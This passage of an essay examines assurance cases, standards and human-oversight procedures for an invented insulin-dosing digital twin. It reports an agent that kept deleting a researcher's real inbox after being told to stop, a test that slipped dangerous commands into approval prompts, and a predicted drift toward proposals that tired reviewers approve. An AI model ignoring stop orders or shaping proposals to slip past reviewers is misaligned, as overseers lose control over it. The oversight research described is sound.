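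The airspace team used a method called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, which the Turing Institute has also tried out on ethical goals for twins. It took those goals from a set of nine principles that Bolton, Enzer and Schooling (2018) proposed in *The Gemini Principles*. They wrote them for a "national digital twin", a planned network of connected twins of the UK's infrastructure, and grouped them under three headings:

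- purpose: public good, value creation and insight;
- trust: security, openness and quality;
- function: federation (twins can connect securely), curation (clear ownership, governance and regulation) and evolution.

Bolton and colleagues deliberately state aims without prescribing methods, and they do not rank the principles. They allow for twins that control equipment in real time but exclude models of identifiable people, so the glucose twin falls outside their scope. They include privacy only as one of several things to protect under "security". A designer could borrow the principles for a medical twin but would have to add most of what matters to a patient.

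*Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins* (Burr, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute and its partners turned the principles into assurance cases. They built a free online tool for writing the arguments and used workshops and a survey to find out which goals mattered in which field. For example, people in healthcare proposed explainability, while those in infrastructure proposed safety. The case studies came from the British Antarctic Survey and a network working on cardiovascular twins, according to a summary by the Digital Twin Hub, a UK practitioners' network and partner in the project.

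The Alan Turing Institute's *Survey Methodology and Information* reports that the team watched four practitioners fill in a draft of the survey, revised it, and then collected only 50 responses over two months, recruiting through newsletters and social media. Thirty-three respondents were in the UK. People who answer a survey about assurance are presumably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the results may make the field look better than it is.

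The Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results* reports that 72% of respondents worked for organisations with no definition or framework for trustworthy and ethical digital twins. Respondents mostly assured technical and economic performance, and dealt with ethical, legal and regulatory properties much less often. Most considered all nine Gemini Principles highly relevant, but many found them only moderately valuable in practice, and one did not know what "public good in perpetuity" would look like.

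Surprisingly, a majority also agreed that they could clearly link their assurance work to ethical principles. Both answers could be honest if people make the link informally, but an outsider would find it hard to inspect a link that nobody has written down. About 64% communicated their assurance work verbally in meetings. When asked about a tool for writing structured arguments, 48% thought it would increase trust in their twins, 38% wanted more information and 14% saw no value in it.

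In September 2024 people from industry, universities and government tried the method on the "quality" principle at a workshop. The Digital Twin Hub's *Navigating trust and ethics in the digital twin landscape* describes lively discussion but gives no outcomes. The project therefore shows that practitioners can use the method and that many like the idea. It is still unknown whether the method finds faults that people would otherwise miss. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in several twins, giving half the auditors an assurance case and the other half ordinary documentation, and counting the faults each group finds.

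### A case for E2, and how an auditor would attack it

This short assurance case for the glucose twin uses invented evidence. The goal claim is that the twin sends a patient's data to the clinic only while the patient's consent is valid. The context is home use with one clinic, the earlier definition of valid consent, and the rule that a withdrawal takes effect when the gateway records it. The strategy is to trace consent from the patient's decision to the transmission of data.

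| Property claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The consent record matches what the patient agreed to | Staff compared 200 records with signed forms and found no mismatch |
| 2. The gateway discards data if consent is not valid | A model-checking proof, plus tests of the code |
| 3. All data leave through the gateway | A diagram of the network |
| 4. The gateway records every withdrawal within a minute | 500 simulated withdrawals, all recorded on time |

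A good auditor would probably start with claim 3, because a diagram shows only what the designers intended. Recording all the traffic leaving the patient's devices for a month might reveal crash reports that carry recent glucose readings to the manufacturer, or a nightly upload that the twin scheduled with a cloud service before the gateway existed. One such leak would defeat the goal even if the other three claims were true.

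The evidence for claim 4 sounds better than it is. If each withdrawal has a probability p of failing, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in 500 trials is

(1 − p)^500

This is about 5% when p is 0.6%, so the test cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of one in 170. Among 10,000 patients who each withdraw consent once, that rate would cause about 60 failures.

The simulated patients are also a problem, because every one of them had a working phone and pressed the right button. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* that a simulated user who always cooperates can make an agent look more reliable than it is. A real patient might tell a nurse instead, and the nurse might forget to enter the withdrawal. By the definition in the context, this withdrawal never took effect, so the twin can go on sending data without violating E2. The operator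 has not lied, but its definition excludes the most worrying failure from the case.

Claim 1 has a similar weakness. Keane and colleagues found that air traffic records often show "descend when ready" as "descend now" because the system enters "descend now" by default. Consent software with a box ticked in advance could similarly record consent by default. If the paper form had the same ticked box, comparing 200 records with 200 forms would not reveal the error.

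Claim 2 has the strongest support. The auditor would mainly check that the version the engineers verified is the version now running.

Wang, He and colleagues suggest deliberately introducing problems during a test, such as stale credentials, late approvals, duplicate orders or a user who revokes permission halfway through. They also report separate judgements on authority, unmet obligations and the quality of the evidence, so that a good overall score cannot hide an unauthorised disclosure. Their examples are designs for experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how many more faults this would catch.

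An auditor should also ask which goals are missing. Even a flawless case for E2 would not establish whether the twin alerts anyone when a patient who has withdrawn consent is in danger.

### What the formal standards cover

Citing the international standards for digital twins does little to shorten an operator's case on ethical goals, because they mainly deal with what a twin is and how its parts connect. ISO/IEC published a vocabulary in 2023 and a maturity model, with indicators for assessing how advanced a twin is, in July 2025. In July 2026 it published a general design for twin systems, *Digital Twin. Reference architecture* (2026). The same month BSI, the British standards body, issued a draft standard with guidance on building the models themselves.

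ISO's *Automation systems and integration*, a specification for industrial twins that was awaiting publication in May 2026, comes closer to covering twins that act. It includes the two-way connection between a machine and its twin, including feedback control. But it is still about architecture and terminology, so a twin could have the structure it describes while sending a patient's data to anyone.

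ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI systems in general, which would include an agentic twin. It calls for policies, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risk and of effects on people, and internal audits, and an independent body can certify the organisation against it. The organisation has to monitor performance, but it decides what to monitor. A hospital could therefore hold a certificate while its twin violated E2, as long as it had a proper process for finding and correcting problems. The certificate is decent evidence that someone is responsible, but weak evidence about any particular transmission.

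The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's report on security and trust in digital twins, NIST IR 8356, treats remote control of physical objects through a twin as a security concern. The report is advisory and sets no requirements that an auditor could test a twin against.

### The Digital Twin Consortium's ten laws

The industry texts are more specific about action. The Digital Twin Consortium, a trade body with over 200 members, published its Industrial AI Agent Manifesto in February 2026. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, summarise its ten laws:

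1. Deterministic validation and execution: the same operating conditions always lead to the same validated action.
2. Physics-aware and process-aware intelligence: agents respect physical limits and models of the process, as well as statistical patterns.
3. Symbolic primacy: explicit rules take precedence over learned models.
4. Separation of control: the agent proposes an action, and something else carries it out.
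5. Emergency stop, human override and graceful degradation to simpler control.
6. Interoperability: agents reach equipment through the twin's models instead of controlling it directly.
7. Auditability and transparency.
8. Progressive autonomy: more autonomy requires more structured safety.
9. Multi-agent safety orchestration: agents with different jobs work under a clear safety hierarchy.
10. Safe and secure continuous learning: what an agent learns takes effect only through a controlled process.

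Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's proposal goes well beyond a management process. Every action must pass a check before it takes effect, much as it would with an enforcer, and they want this check built into the architecture so that no code path avoids it. They also suggest that operators ask whether they can reproduce any decision by restoring the conditions in which the agent made it.

The laws are mostly about safety and control, though. None of them deals with consent or fairness, so they would help an operator enforce E2 but would not lead anyone to write it. They also rely on the twin to validate what the agent proposes, which works if the twin is an independent source of information. But in the glucose example, the agent's proposal and the check use the same forecast, so the check could miss an error in that forecast.

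There is a clear commercial interest here. Van Schalkwyk is chief executive of XMPro, which sells software for industrial twins and agents, and Whiteley works for another company, Axomem. They advise agent developers to consider partnerships with twin vendors, and they recommend digital twins as the "governance infrastructure" needed by operators who fail a five-question checklist. They include a disclaimer that the opinions are their own. The commercial interest does not make the laws wrong, and several are standard engineering practice. But Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley name no site and give no test result to support their statement that such systems already work in hospitals and power plants, and the consortium had not yet developed procedures for testing compliance.

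In August 2026 the consortium announced a broader design, the Digital Twin System Framework, which divides a system into four layers: data, context, decisions and actuation (Digital Twin Consortium, 2026). For a pump in a water treatment plant, the first layer collects vibration readings and the second compares them with the pump's normal limits. The third confirms who has authority to act and chooses a response, and the fourth carries it out, perhaps by slowing the pump or sending a repair crew. The framework takes its rules for the actuation layer from the manifesto, so it adds a place for the check but no new ethical requirement. XMPro's chief executive, who co-chairs the working group behind the manifesto, praises the framework in the announcement.

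### Principles for AI agents in general

In May 2026, Singapore organised an AI safety meeting that led to ten principles for managing AI agents, with contributors from companies, universities and governments. The principles cover least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, resilience to attack, stability among interacting agents, runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

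Two of these apply most directly to deployment. Validated deployment requires an agent to meet release criteria that reflect its autonomy and the sensitivity of its setting, and there should also be criteria for updating and withdrawing it. Runtime assurance means continually checking that the agent still has the properties its evaluators approved. This monitoring must be independent of the agent's own reports, which for the glucose twin would mean checking network traffic instead of asking the twin what it had sent.

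The principles are not binding, and they cover agents in general rather than digital twins specifically. Many of the examples of good practice came from companies that sell agents, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The principles also do not address agents that work as their engineers intended but pursue the wrong goal, which is a large omission from an ethical standpoint.

| Text | Status | Does it cover twins that act? | Does it call for a check during operation? |
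|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC twin standards | Voluntary, some still in preparation | Yes, in broad terms | Not in their stated scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Yes, as AI systems | Monitoring, but the organisation chooses what |
| NIST IR 8356 | Advisory report | As a security concern | No requirement |
| Industrial AI Agent Manifesto | Voluntary industry text | Yes | Yes, before every action |
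| Digital Twin System Framework | Voluntary industry text | Yes | Yes, through the manifesto |
| Principles from the Singapore meeting | Non-binding | As AI agents | Yes, independent of the agent |

### Arguments written to persuade

The obvious worry about assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the danger. This was partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was safe anyway, and treated the case as paperwork.

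Twins seem at least as exposed to this. In the Turing Institute's survey, 68% of respondents assured their twins in-house, mostly with teams that did not specialise in assurance, and only 6% used outside services. The organisations that built the airspace twin also produced its assurance case, and one of the case's authors also leads work on the assurance method. They are candid about the gaps in the case, but a company selling a product has less reason to be.

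Outside auditors can help if they get the raw evidence and can run their own tests, but some of the same pressure returns if the operator chooses and pays them. Requiring a record of every serious attempt to refute the assurance case, including successful ones, would also help. If the record shows no failed claims, it is more likely that nobody tested the case very hard than that the first draft was perfect.

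*Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (2026), a systematic review, argues that developers should build in trustworthiness from the earliest stages of design and not leave it to later assurance. A team that writes down claim 3 before building the glucose twin may notice that it has no way to show where data go, and can easily add one. After launch, adding one is harder, and the team is more tempted to settle for a diagram.

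### Keeping a case up to date

An assurance case also becomes outdated. When Keane and colleagues wrote theirs, the airspace twin's prediction model was trained on data from July to September 2019. The model may still predict well, but showing this requires newer evidence. Their scenario generator needs a separate claim for each language model, so the results for GPT-5 do not carry over to a successor. The case for a twin that adjusts itself every night could be out of date within a week.

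The response is to connect the assurance case to live evidence. Keane and colleagues propose several checks for when the airspace twin follows live traffic. One would warn if the data arrived too late. Another would monitor whether incoming data stay within the conditions for which the team has evidence, and would warn the agents when to stop trusting the predictions. In a future operational system, an agent could then hand back control. The glucose twin might give a similar warning when a patient starts a medicine that nobody in the training data was taking.

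The glucose twin's operator could also make execution permits depend on the property claims. If the gateway's network monitor found data going to an unknown address, Claim 3 would lose its support, the goal claim would fail as a result, and the permit to send data would be void until someone investigated. The assurance case would then limit what the twin does between audits.

There is little evidence yet on how well this works for twins. The airspace team was still developing its live-data capability when it described these checks. The nearest industrial example is at a hydrocarbon processing plant. The Digital Twin Consortium (2026) announced in July that a twin there now runs each candidate action through a simulation, a causal model and a safety check. It then carries out the action, recommends it to an operator or holds it, depending on the result and the system's confidence. The announcement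 gives no figures for errors or for how often the safety check intervenes. The system checks actions but has no assurance case that updates itself.

Live evidence also builds up faster for some claims than for others. The glucose twin produces hundreds of readings a day, so a drop in forecast accuracy should show up quickly. Patients rarely withdraw consent, and a month without a withdrawal adds no evidence for claim 4. The operator could fill this gap by enrolling a few dummy patients who withdraw at random times and by different routes, including a phone call to a nurse.

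## Keeping decisions with people

Suppose the glucose twin's patient refuses a dose at three in the morning. The forecast is 320 mg/dL, and the illness may already have clouded the patient's judgement. Under E3, the twin withholds the dose and alerts a clinician. Its makers could instead have let it give the insulin despite the refusal, and they could have verified and enforced that rule and written an assurance case for it. Many people would still object that a machine should not make this decision.

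### Why some decisions need a person

The objection is partly about responsibility. A patient whose refusal is overridden can reasonably ask why, and deserves an answer from a person who understood the situation and chose to act. The twin's log can show that the forecast crossed a threshold and triggered a rule, but nobody weighed this patient's reasons for refusing.

Being able to sue a company over an agent's mistake is not quite the same as having a person make the decision. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an Air Canada chatbot that mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare. In 2024, a tribunal held the airline to the offer. The ruling settled who had to pay for the mistake, but a patient whose refusal has been overridden probably cares more about whether anyone considered that refusal beforehand than about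 who pays.

Software cannot take on this responsibility, though some vendors describe it as if it could. A bad result has no consequences for the software, and an injured customer will still have to complain to the company using it. Dotson (2026) writes in *HelloTwin launches 'Digital Authority' to bring governed AI agents to the enterprise* that HelloTwin's AI twin of a business holds a mandate and "owns the result".

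A better reply is that people did choose. The makers wrote the rule and a doctor prescribed the device, so they can answer for what it does. This is convincing for E1, because the makers had the relevant cases in mind when they wrote it. It is less convincing for refusals, because patients refuse for reasons that nobody could list in advance, including a correct suspicion that the sensor is faulty. The argument from responsibility therefore supports reserving some decisions for people and leaving most doses to the twin.

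In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue from risk instead. They rank systems on five levels by how much control people give up. At the first level, an AI model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it picks tools and their settings; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. They compared benefits and risks for 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency, and concluded that risks to people grow with autonomy. They found no clear benefit in the fifth level.

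They oppose only the top level of autonomy and think partly autonomous systems offer a better balance. The glucose twin chooses among doses that its makers allow, so it would be at the fourth level at most. Their argument supports human control over what the twin *can* do, but doesn't show that a person must approve each dose.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realised the mistake. A clinician who sees only the twin's own forecast has no second source of evidence to compare it with.

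### Speed, scale and human error

The case for leaving people out is strongest for routine doses. A twin that reconsiders the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so seven patients would generate about 2,000. If a clinician spent 30 seconds approving each one, the work would take

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds ≈ 16.7 hours

This is more than two eight-hour shifts every day for seven patients. Many of the decisions would also come at night, and a dose may no longer be right if approval takes an hour.

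People are also inconsistent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that mood, hunger and lack of sleep do not affect software as they do people, and they report the view that powerful AI could offset human error. They reply that the language models behind many agents are themselves highly inconsistent. This reply is good for an agent that plans in natural language but weak for a small, tested dosing program.

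### Four procedures

Operators can involve people in at least four ways, which make very different demands on them.

| Procedure | What the person must do | What the interface must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Judge each action on its merits, all day | The effect of each action in plain words |
| Approval above a risk threshold | Judge the difficult cases and check a sample of the rest | The reason for escalation, and evidence besides the twin's forecast |
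| Supervision with a stop control | Notice trouble in time and know how to take over | A live view of the twin, and a stop that does not depend on the agent |
| Advice only | Form an independent view, then decide and act | The evidence first and the advice second |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's agent platform offers two forms of approval, simple confirmation and "return of control". The second lets the person change an action's details or add context before it goes ahead. It suits the glucose twin better because a patient about to go for a long run can add that information, which the twin lacks and simple confirmation gives them no way to enter.

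### What reviewers catch

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest recent test of human approval. Claude Code is a coding agent that traditionally asked users before running commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

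These results are terrible, though the testers were in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also published them to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Its usage data are consistent with the results, since users approve 97% of individual prompts. But they reject 39% of Claude's plans. This is some evidence that people engage more with a question about the overall approach than with a stream of small requests, though plans may also need correcting more often.

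Yan's experiment, in which people supervised an agent through a simulated day, gave much better results. The 34 participants who reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went beyond the assigned task. Excluding a harmless call to the airport, which 30 of them allowed, the figure is about 68%. Participants saw each action described in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had much more reason to stay alert than a reviewer who sees one bad action in a thousand.

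They also spent only 142 seconds on the 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, 2,000 approvals would take about 4.4 hours, but eight seconds is hardly enough to check a dose against a patient's notes. Participants reported high control under all three permission systems that Yan tested, including the one that blocked the least overreach, so an operator shouldn't treat a user's feeling of control as evidence that the oversight works.

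Unclear prompts make user review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without explaining its effect. The same problem could easily arise if an insulin pump asked a patient to approve a new "basal rate" without explaining how it would affect their glucose overnight.

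### Approving only the risky actions

A risk threshold cuts the clinician's workload. If the twin escalates 5% of its 2,000 daily actions, the clinician spends 50 minutes reviewing 100 actions. At 2%, the clinician spends 20 minutes reviewing 40.

The effect on safety depends on two numbers. Let s be the share of harmful actions that the threshold escalates and r the share of those that the reviewer then rejects. The share of harmful actions stopped is

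s × r

Whether full review or a threshold stops more harmful actions depends on how quickly reviewers' attention fades. Under full review, s is 100%, but almost all of the 2,000 prompts come after the fiftieth. If r is then 5%, as in Anthropic's test, review stops 5% of the harmful actions. If a threshold instead escalates only 40 actions, including 70% of the harmful ones, and a fresher reviewer rejects 17% of those harmful actions, review stops about 12% with a fiftieth of the work. But if reviewers caught 60% however long they worked, full review would stop 60% and the threshold 42%.

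Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, got a similar result by simulating a reviewer who tires. In the simulation, escalating 64 to 72% of a deliberately difficult set of actions was safer than escalating all of them. Neither calculation gives an acceptable rate for an insulin pump.

Fewer prompts may not make people more careful, either. In another part of Yan's experiment, a language model escalated ten of the 18 actions, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who reviewed everything.

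A threshold also misses harmful actions that look safe. Yan tested a separate classifier that sorted an agent's tools by their consequences, so that a user could forbid, for example, anything that deletes data. It failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending its uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the classifier was confident in most of its errors. The glucose twin would have the same problem if it used its own forecast to assess risk, since a dangerous dose looks routine when the forecast wrongly shows normal glucose. A score for single actions can also miss a series of small increases that add up to a large one. And if the twin fails to alert someone when it should, there is no proposed action to escalate.

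One remedy is to reserve some decisions for clinicians by type instead of by risk score. A clinician could always decide whether to override a refusal, change the dose limits or share data with a new organisation, whatever risk the twin estimates. Seven patients might require a few such decisions a month, so a clinician could spend twenty minutes on each and talk to the patient. This fits the argument from responsibility much better than asking clinicians to approve thousands of decisions.

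### Supervision with a stop control

Supervision lets the twin act without asking, while a person watches and can intervene. Experienced users of coding agents seem to prefer this. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users stopped approving each step but interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they were still paying attention. This evidence may not apply to a twin that delivers doses, because a delivered dose can't be undone the way many programming mistakes can.

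The stop button has to work even if the agent ignores instructions. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and carried on when told to stop. The glucose twin's stop button should therefore connect directly to the pump, and it should return the pump to the background dose the doctor set instead of stopping all insulin.

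Keeping the person able to take over is the harder problem. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice the more a system does by itself, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A patient who has not calculated a dose for two years may know that something is wrong but not how much insulin to take. A sleeping patient cannot supervise anything without an alarm.

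### A twin that only advises

The most cautious option is to let the twin recommend doses and leave every decision to the patient or clinician. This loses most of the benefit at night, and the person may still end up following the twin's recommendations.

This worry predates language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

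Recent work suggests that people still follow wrong advice from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct an error if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct advice helped a great deal but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The paper adds that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

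Moral advice may influence people in a similar way. In the experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral choices after what they believed was an autonomous AI had given its answers. The answers were recordings played by a hidden assistant, and some included a short justification, such as minimising harm. The paper presents conformity to the AI as one way algorithms change people's moral decisions. A twin that recommends overriding a refusal could therefore influence the clinician, even though the clinician formally decides.

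There is also some good evidence that people do not always rely too much on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks like those in their real work. Three of the nine also tested experts on such tasks, and found much weaker effects. Several of the others used online workers who had no stake in the task and were probably rushing. A diabetes specialist with a familiar patient may therefore do considerably better than Anthropic's testers. But the radiologists show that expertise is not always enough, and most patients are not specialists.

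### Making review work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list many ways to support reviewers, such as having them record their own decision before they see the system's. This would help a clinician think about a refusal before reading the twin's advice. The interface should probably also accept "not sure", since *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice has this effect even when it is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

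Another method is to plant known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. The clinic could occasionally show a clinician an absurd dose for a dummy patient, and arrange a break or more training if the clinician misses it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend regular practice without AI, shifts that limit fatigue, and giving the review to someone who does not benefit from approving. They warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance.

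They describe a further danger for systems that learn from approval. If the glucose twin treats each approval as a sign that its proposal was good, it may learn to make proposals that tired people accept, with confident summaries and few awkward details. They predict this feedback loop but have not measured it. It is still a good reason not to train the twin on approvals unless someone has checked the quality of those approvals.

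These measures are sensible, and several work even when the reviewer's judgement has declined. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi compiled them from earlier research and still call for tests of such protocols, so a clinic that adopts them should measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

### AI stand-ins for people

An unconscious patient cannot make a decision that has been reserved for them. If a company has trained a language model on the patient's messages, so that it writes and argues much as the patient does, could the model accept or refuse treatment on their behalf? *Beyond Deepfakes*, an attempt at international consensus on the ethics of such "digital duplicates", lists medical decision-making among their proposed uses. Existing examples are more modest, such as LuFlot, a chatbot built from the work of the philosopher Luciano Floridi that lets students discuss his ideas, which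 Fenwick and Jurcys (2025) describe in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed five conditions that would make a duplicate permissible. As Fenwick and Jurcys summarise them, they are:

- consent: the person has authorised the duplicate;
- minimal positive value: it serves some constructive purpose;
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with a duplicate;
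- harm mitigation: its creators anticipate and prevent foreseeable harms, such as deception;
- contextual integrity: it appears only in suitable settings and does not replace a person whose presence matters.

A duplicate that meets these conditions may still be a bad idea, because the conditions define only what is permissible. Fenwick and Jurcys also report several criticisms. Miyahara and Shimizu argue that the conditions overlook the value lost when someone clones a rare talent. Singh and colleagues worry that relying on such technology could weaken people's practical wisdom. Kozlovski and Makhortykh point to chatbots of the dead, which challenge ordinary ideas about respect and mourning.

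Fenwick and Jurcys complain that the conditions don't settle who owns the data or how anyone would enforce the rules. They want people to control the data behind their duplicates, with access closed by default, and to have the right to delete the duplicates. Jurcys co-founded a personal data company, which would presumably benefit from such rules, but the conditions do leave a gap, because a patient's consent means little if a company can keep using the model after the patient withdraws consent.

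For a duplicate that makes decisions, the largest gap is between consent and a mandate. Consent permits a company to build and use the duplicate, and would have to cover which messages and records go into the model, who may consult it, for what purposes, and what happens after retraining or death. A mandate is a separate and much bigger step because it gives the duplicate authority to decide. For example, a patient might happily let a duplicate chat with their grandchildren but never want it to refuse insulin on their behalf.

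The mandate would have to specify the decisions it covers, the event that activates it, the person who confirms that event, and the date or event that ends it. It should also not exceed the patient's own powers. Gabriel and colleagues suggest as a starting point that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user. A patient who may refuse a treatment but may not prescribe one could pass on only the power to refuse.

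Patients can normally cancel a mandate when they dislike how someone uses it, but a digital twin's mandate takes effect just when the patient can no longer cancel it. The patient would need to name a person who can suspend the twin, and that person might as well make the decision instead.

It seems better for a relative or clinician to consult the stand-in, make the decision and answer for it afterwards, even if the stand-in predicts the patient's answers accurately. A prediction that the patient would refuse is useful evidence about their wishes, but the patient has not refused. The relative or clinician may find it hard to disagree with something that sounds like the patient, so they should write down their own view before consulting it.

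## Written rules or learned judgement

The glucose twin makes most of its decisions alone, even if a clinic reserves the hardest ones for people. One way to guide the twin's decisions is to write ethical standards as conditions that a machine can check. The other is to train the agent until it can judge new cases for itself.

People can read written rules, argue about them and test them before anyone gets hurt, but nobody can list every situation in advance, which is the argument for learned judgement. The choice depends largely on how often each method fails and how easily people can find the failures.

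### How people derive the rules

Townsend and colleagues derive SLEEC rules from principles in five stages:

1. People choose the principles that matter in the setting. The starting list is seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and not harming others, plus principles from law and ethics codes, such as privacy.
2. They match each principle, or a proxy such as consent, to what the agent can do, and write simple preliminary rules.
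3. They look for ways in which each rule could damage another principle.
4. Where principles conflict, they decide which matters more in this setting.
5. They add exceptions, record how the new rule affects each principle, and return to stage 3.

The care robot's curtain rule gained its exceptions for undressed and distressed users this way, one per pass. Another exception could cover a dark room at night, when nobody can see in.

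Each exception records a human judgement, the first that privacy outweighs autonomy and the second that severe distress outweighs privacy. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that applying principles is "never mechanical" and "always involves judgement". Rules let people exercise that judgement in advance, when they have time to think and can consult others.

The list of exceptions is never complete. Townsend and colleagues suggest stopping when another round would not increase anyone's confidence in the rule. This is sensible, but the rule will still handle some cases badly. The robot would also use machine learning to detect distress, so it could follow the rule perfectly and still open the curtains because it had misread someone's face.

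### Finding faults in a set of rules

People struggle to see how a few dozen rules interact. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that translates the rules into logic and searches for faults. A later paper on the tool, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), lists five kinds of fault. The examples here are invented.

| Fault | Meaning | Example for the glucose twin |
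|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | One rule requires an alert after every refusal, and another forbids it |
| Situational conflict | Rules conflict only in some circumstances | E2 and E3 conflict if the patient has withdrawn consent |
| Redundancy | Other rules already imply this one | A ban on increases below 60 mg/dL adds nothing to E1 |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent the system from doing its job | The twin may not change the dose while the patient sleeps |
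| Insufficiency | The rules permit something people want to prevent | The twin raises the dose just before the patient goes for a run |

To test whether a rule r is redundant, the tool looks for a course of events that satisfies

(all the other rules) ∧ ¬r

A rule r is redundant if every course of events that obeys the other rules also obeys r. To find a gap in the rules, someone first describes an unwanted event. The tool then looks for a course of events that includes that event and breaks no rule, and displays any it finds step by step.

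Whether two rules conflict can depend on timing. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, before the robot has opened them, another rule forbids opening them for the next 30 minutes. The ban covers all the remaining time, so the robot must break one of the rules, though each is reasonable by itself. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) advises resolving conflicts before looking for gaps, because contradictory rules can distort the search.

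Feng and colleagues tried the tool on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a drone that detects tree disease and a hospital triage system. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written the rules and reviewed them by hand, which probably explains why the tool found no vacuous conflicts. It found 20 situational conflicts, eight redundancies, two cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 gaps. (These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 62.) The tool analysed each system in less than a minute.

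This is good evidence that careful people miss faults in their own rules. Every system had at least one gap. Each conflict arose only under particular settings of two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions the system tracked, so a reader could easily overlook it.

However, people still have to decide what counts as a gap. The rule writers dismissed six of the tool's other warnings as spurious, and in one case they had to discuss whether it was bad to let patients disconnect their own health sensors. More seriously, the tool finds a gap only after someone has described the concern, so it will not check for the case of the patient's run if nobody thinks of it. The rule writers were also co-authors of the paper, though they worked separately from the tool's developers, and there was no control group. The study therefore doesn't show that the repaired rules would lead to better treatment of patients.

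### Four experts and a dispute about consent

De Sanctis and colleagues checked the nine rules for their diabetes-coaching robot by interviewing four experts, one at a time. They asked whether each rule would prevent unethical behaviour, whether it matched the principles assigned to it and whether any rules were missing. They revised the rules between interviews. The experts found most of the rules correct and effective, and one proposed a new rule for patients who complain during exercise.

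One disagreement was about the exception that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent or authorisation. De Sanctis and colleagues had classed this exception as protecting autonomy. Two experts agreed, but a third objected that it states a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy. De Sanctis and colleagues accepted the objection. They also recorded whom each principle concerns, because the fourth expert pointed out that the rule affects both the patient and the person asking.

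The robot behaves the same way under either label, but the label could matter when someone revises the rule. For example, E2 and E3 conflict over alerts after a patient withdraws consent. If E2 only states a legal duty, a lawyer could look for an emergency exception and add any that exists. If E2 protects autonomy, the designers should also ask whether this patient would want the alert. A change in the law would be a reason to drop E2 if it is purely a legal rule, but not if it protects autonomy.

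Two of the experts interviewed worked on the exception for a patient who wants the door closed in a warm room, yet its published wording probably contains a mistaken "not". The mistake may have appeared later, but either way, expert approval is a poor substitute for checking the final text.

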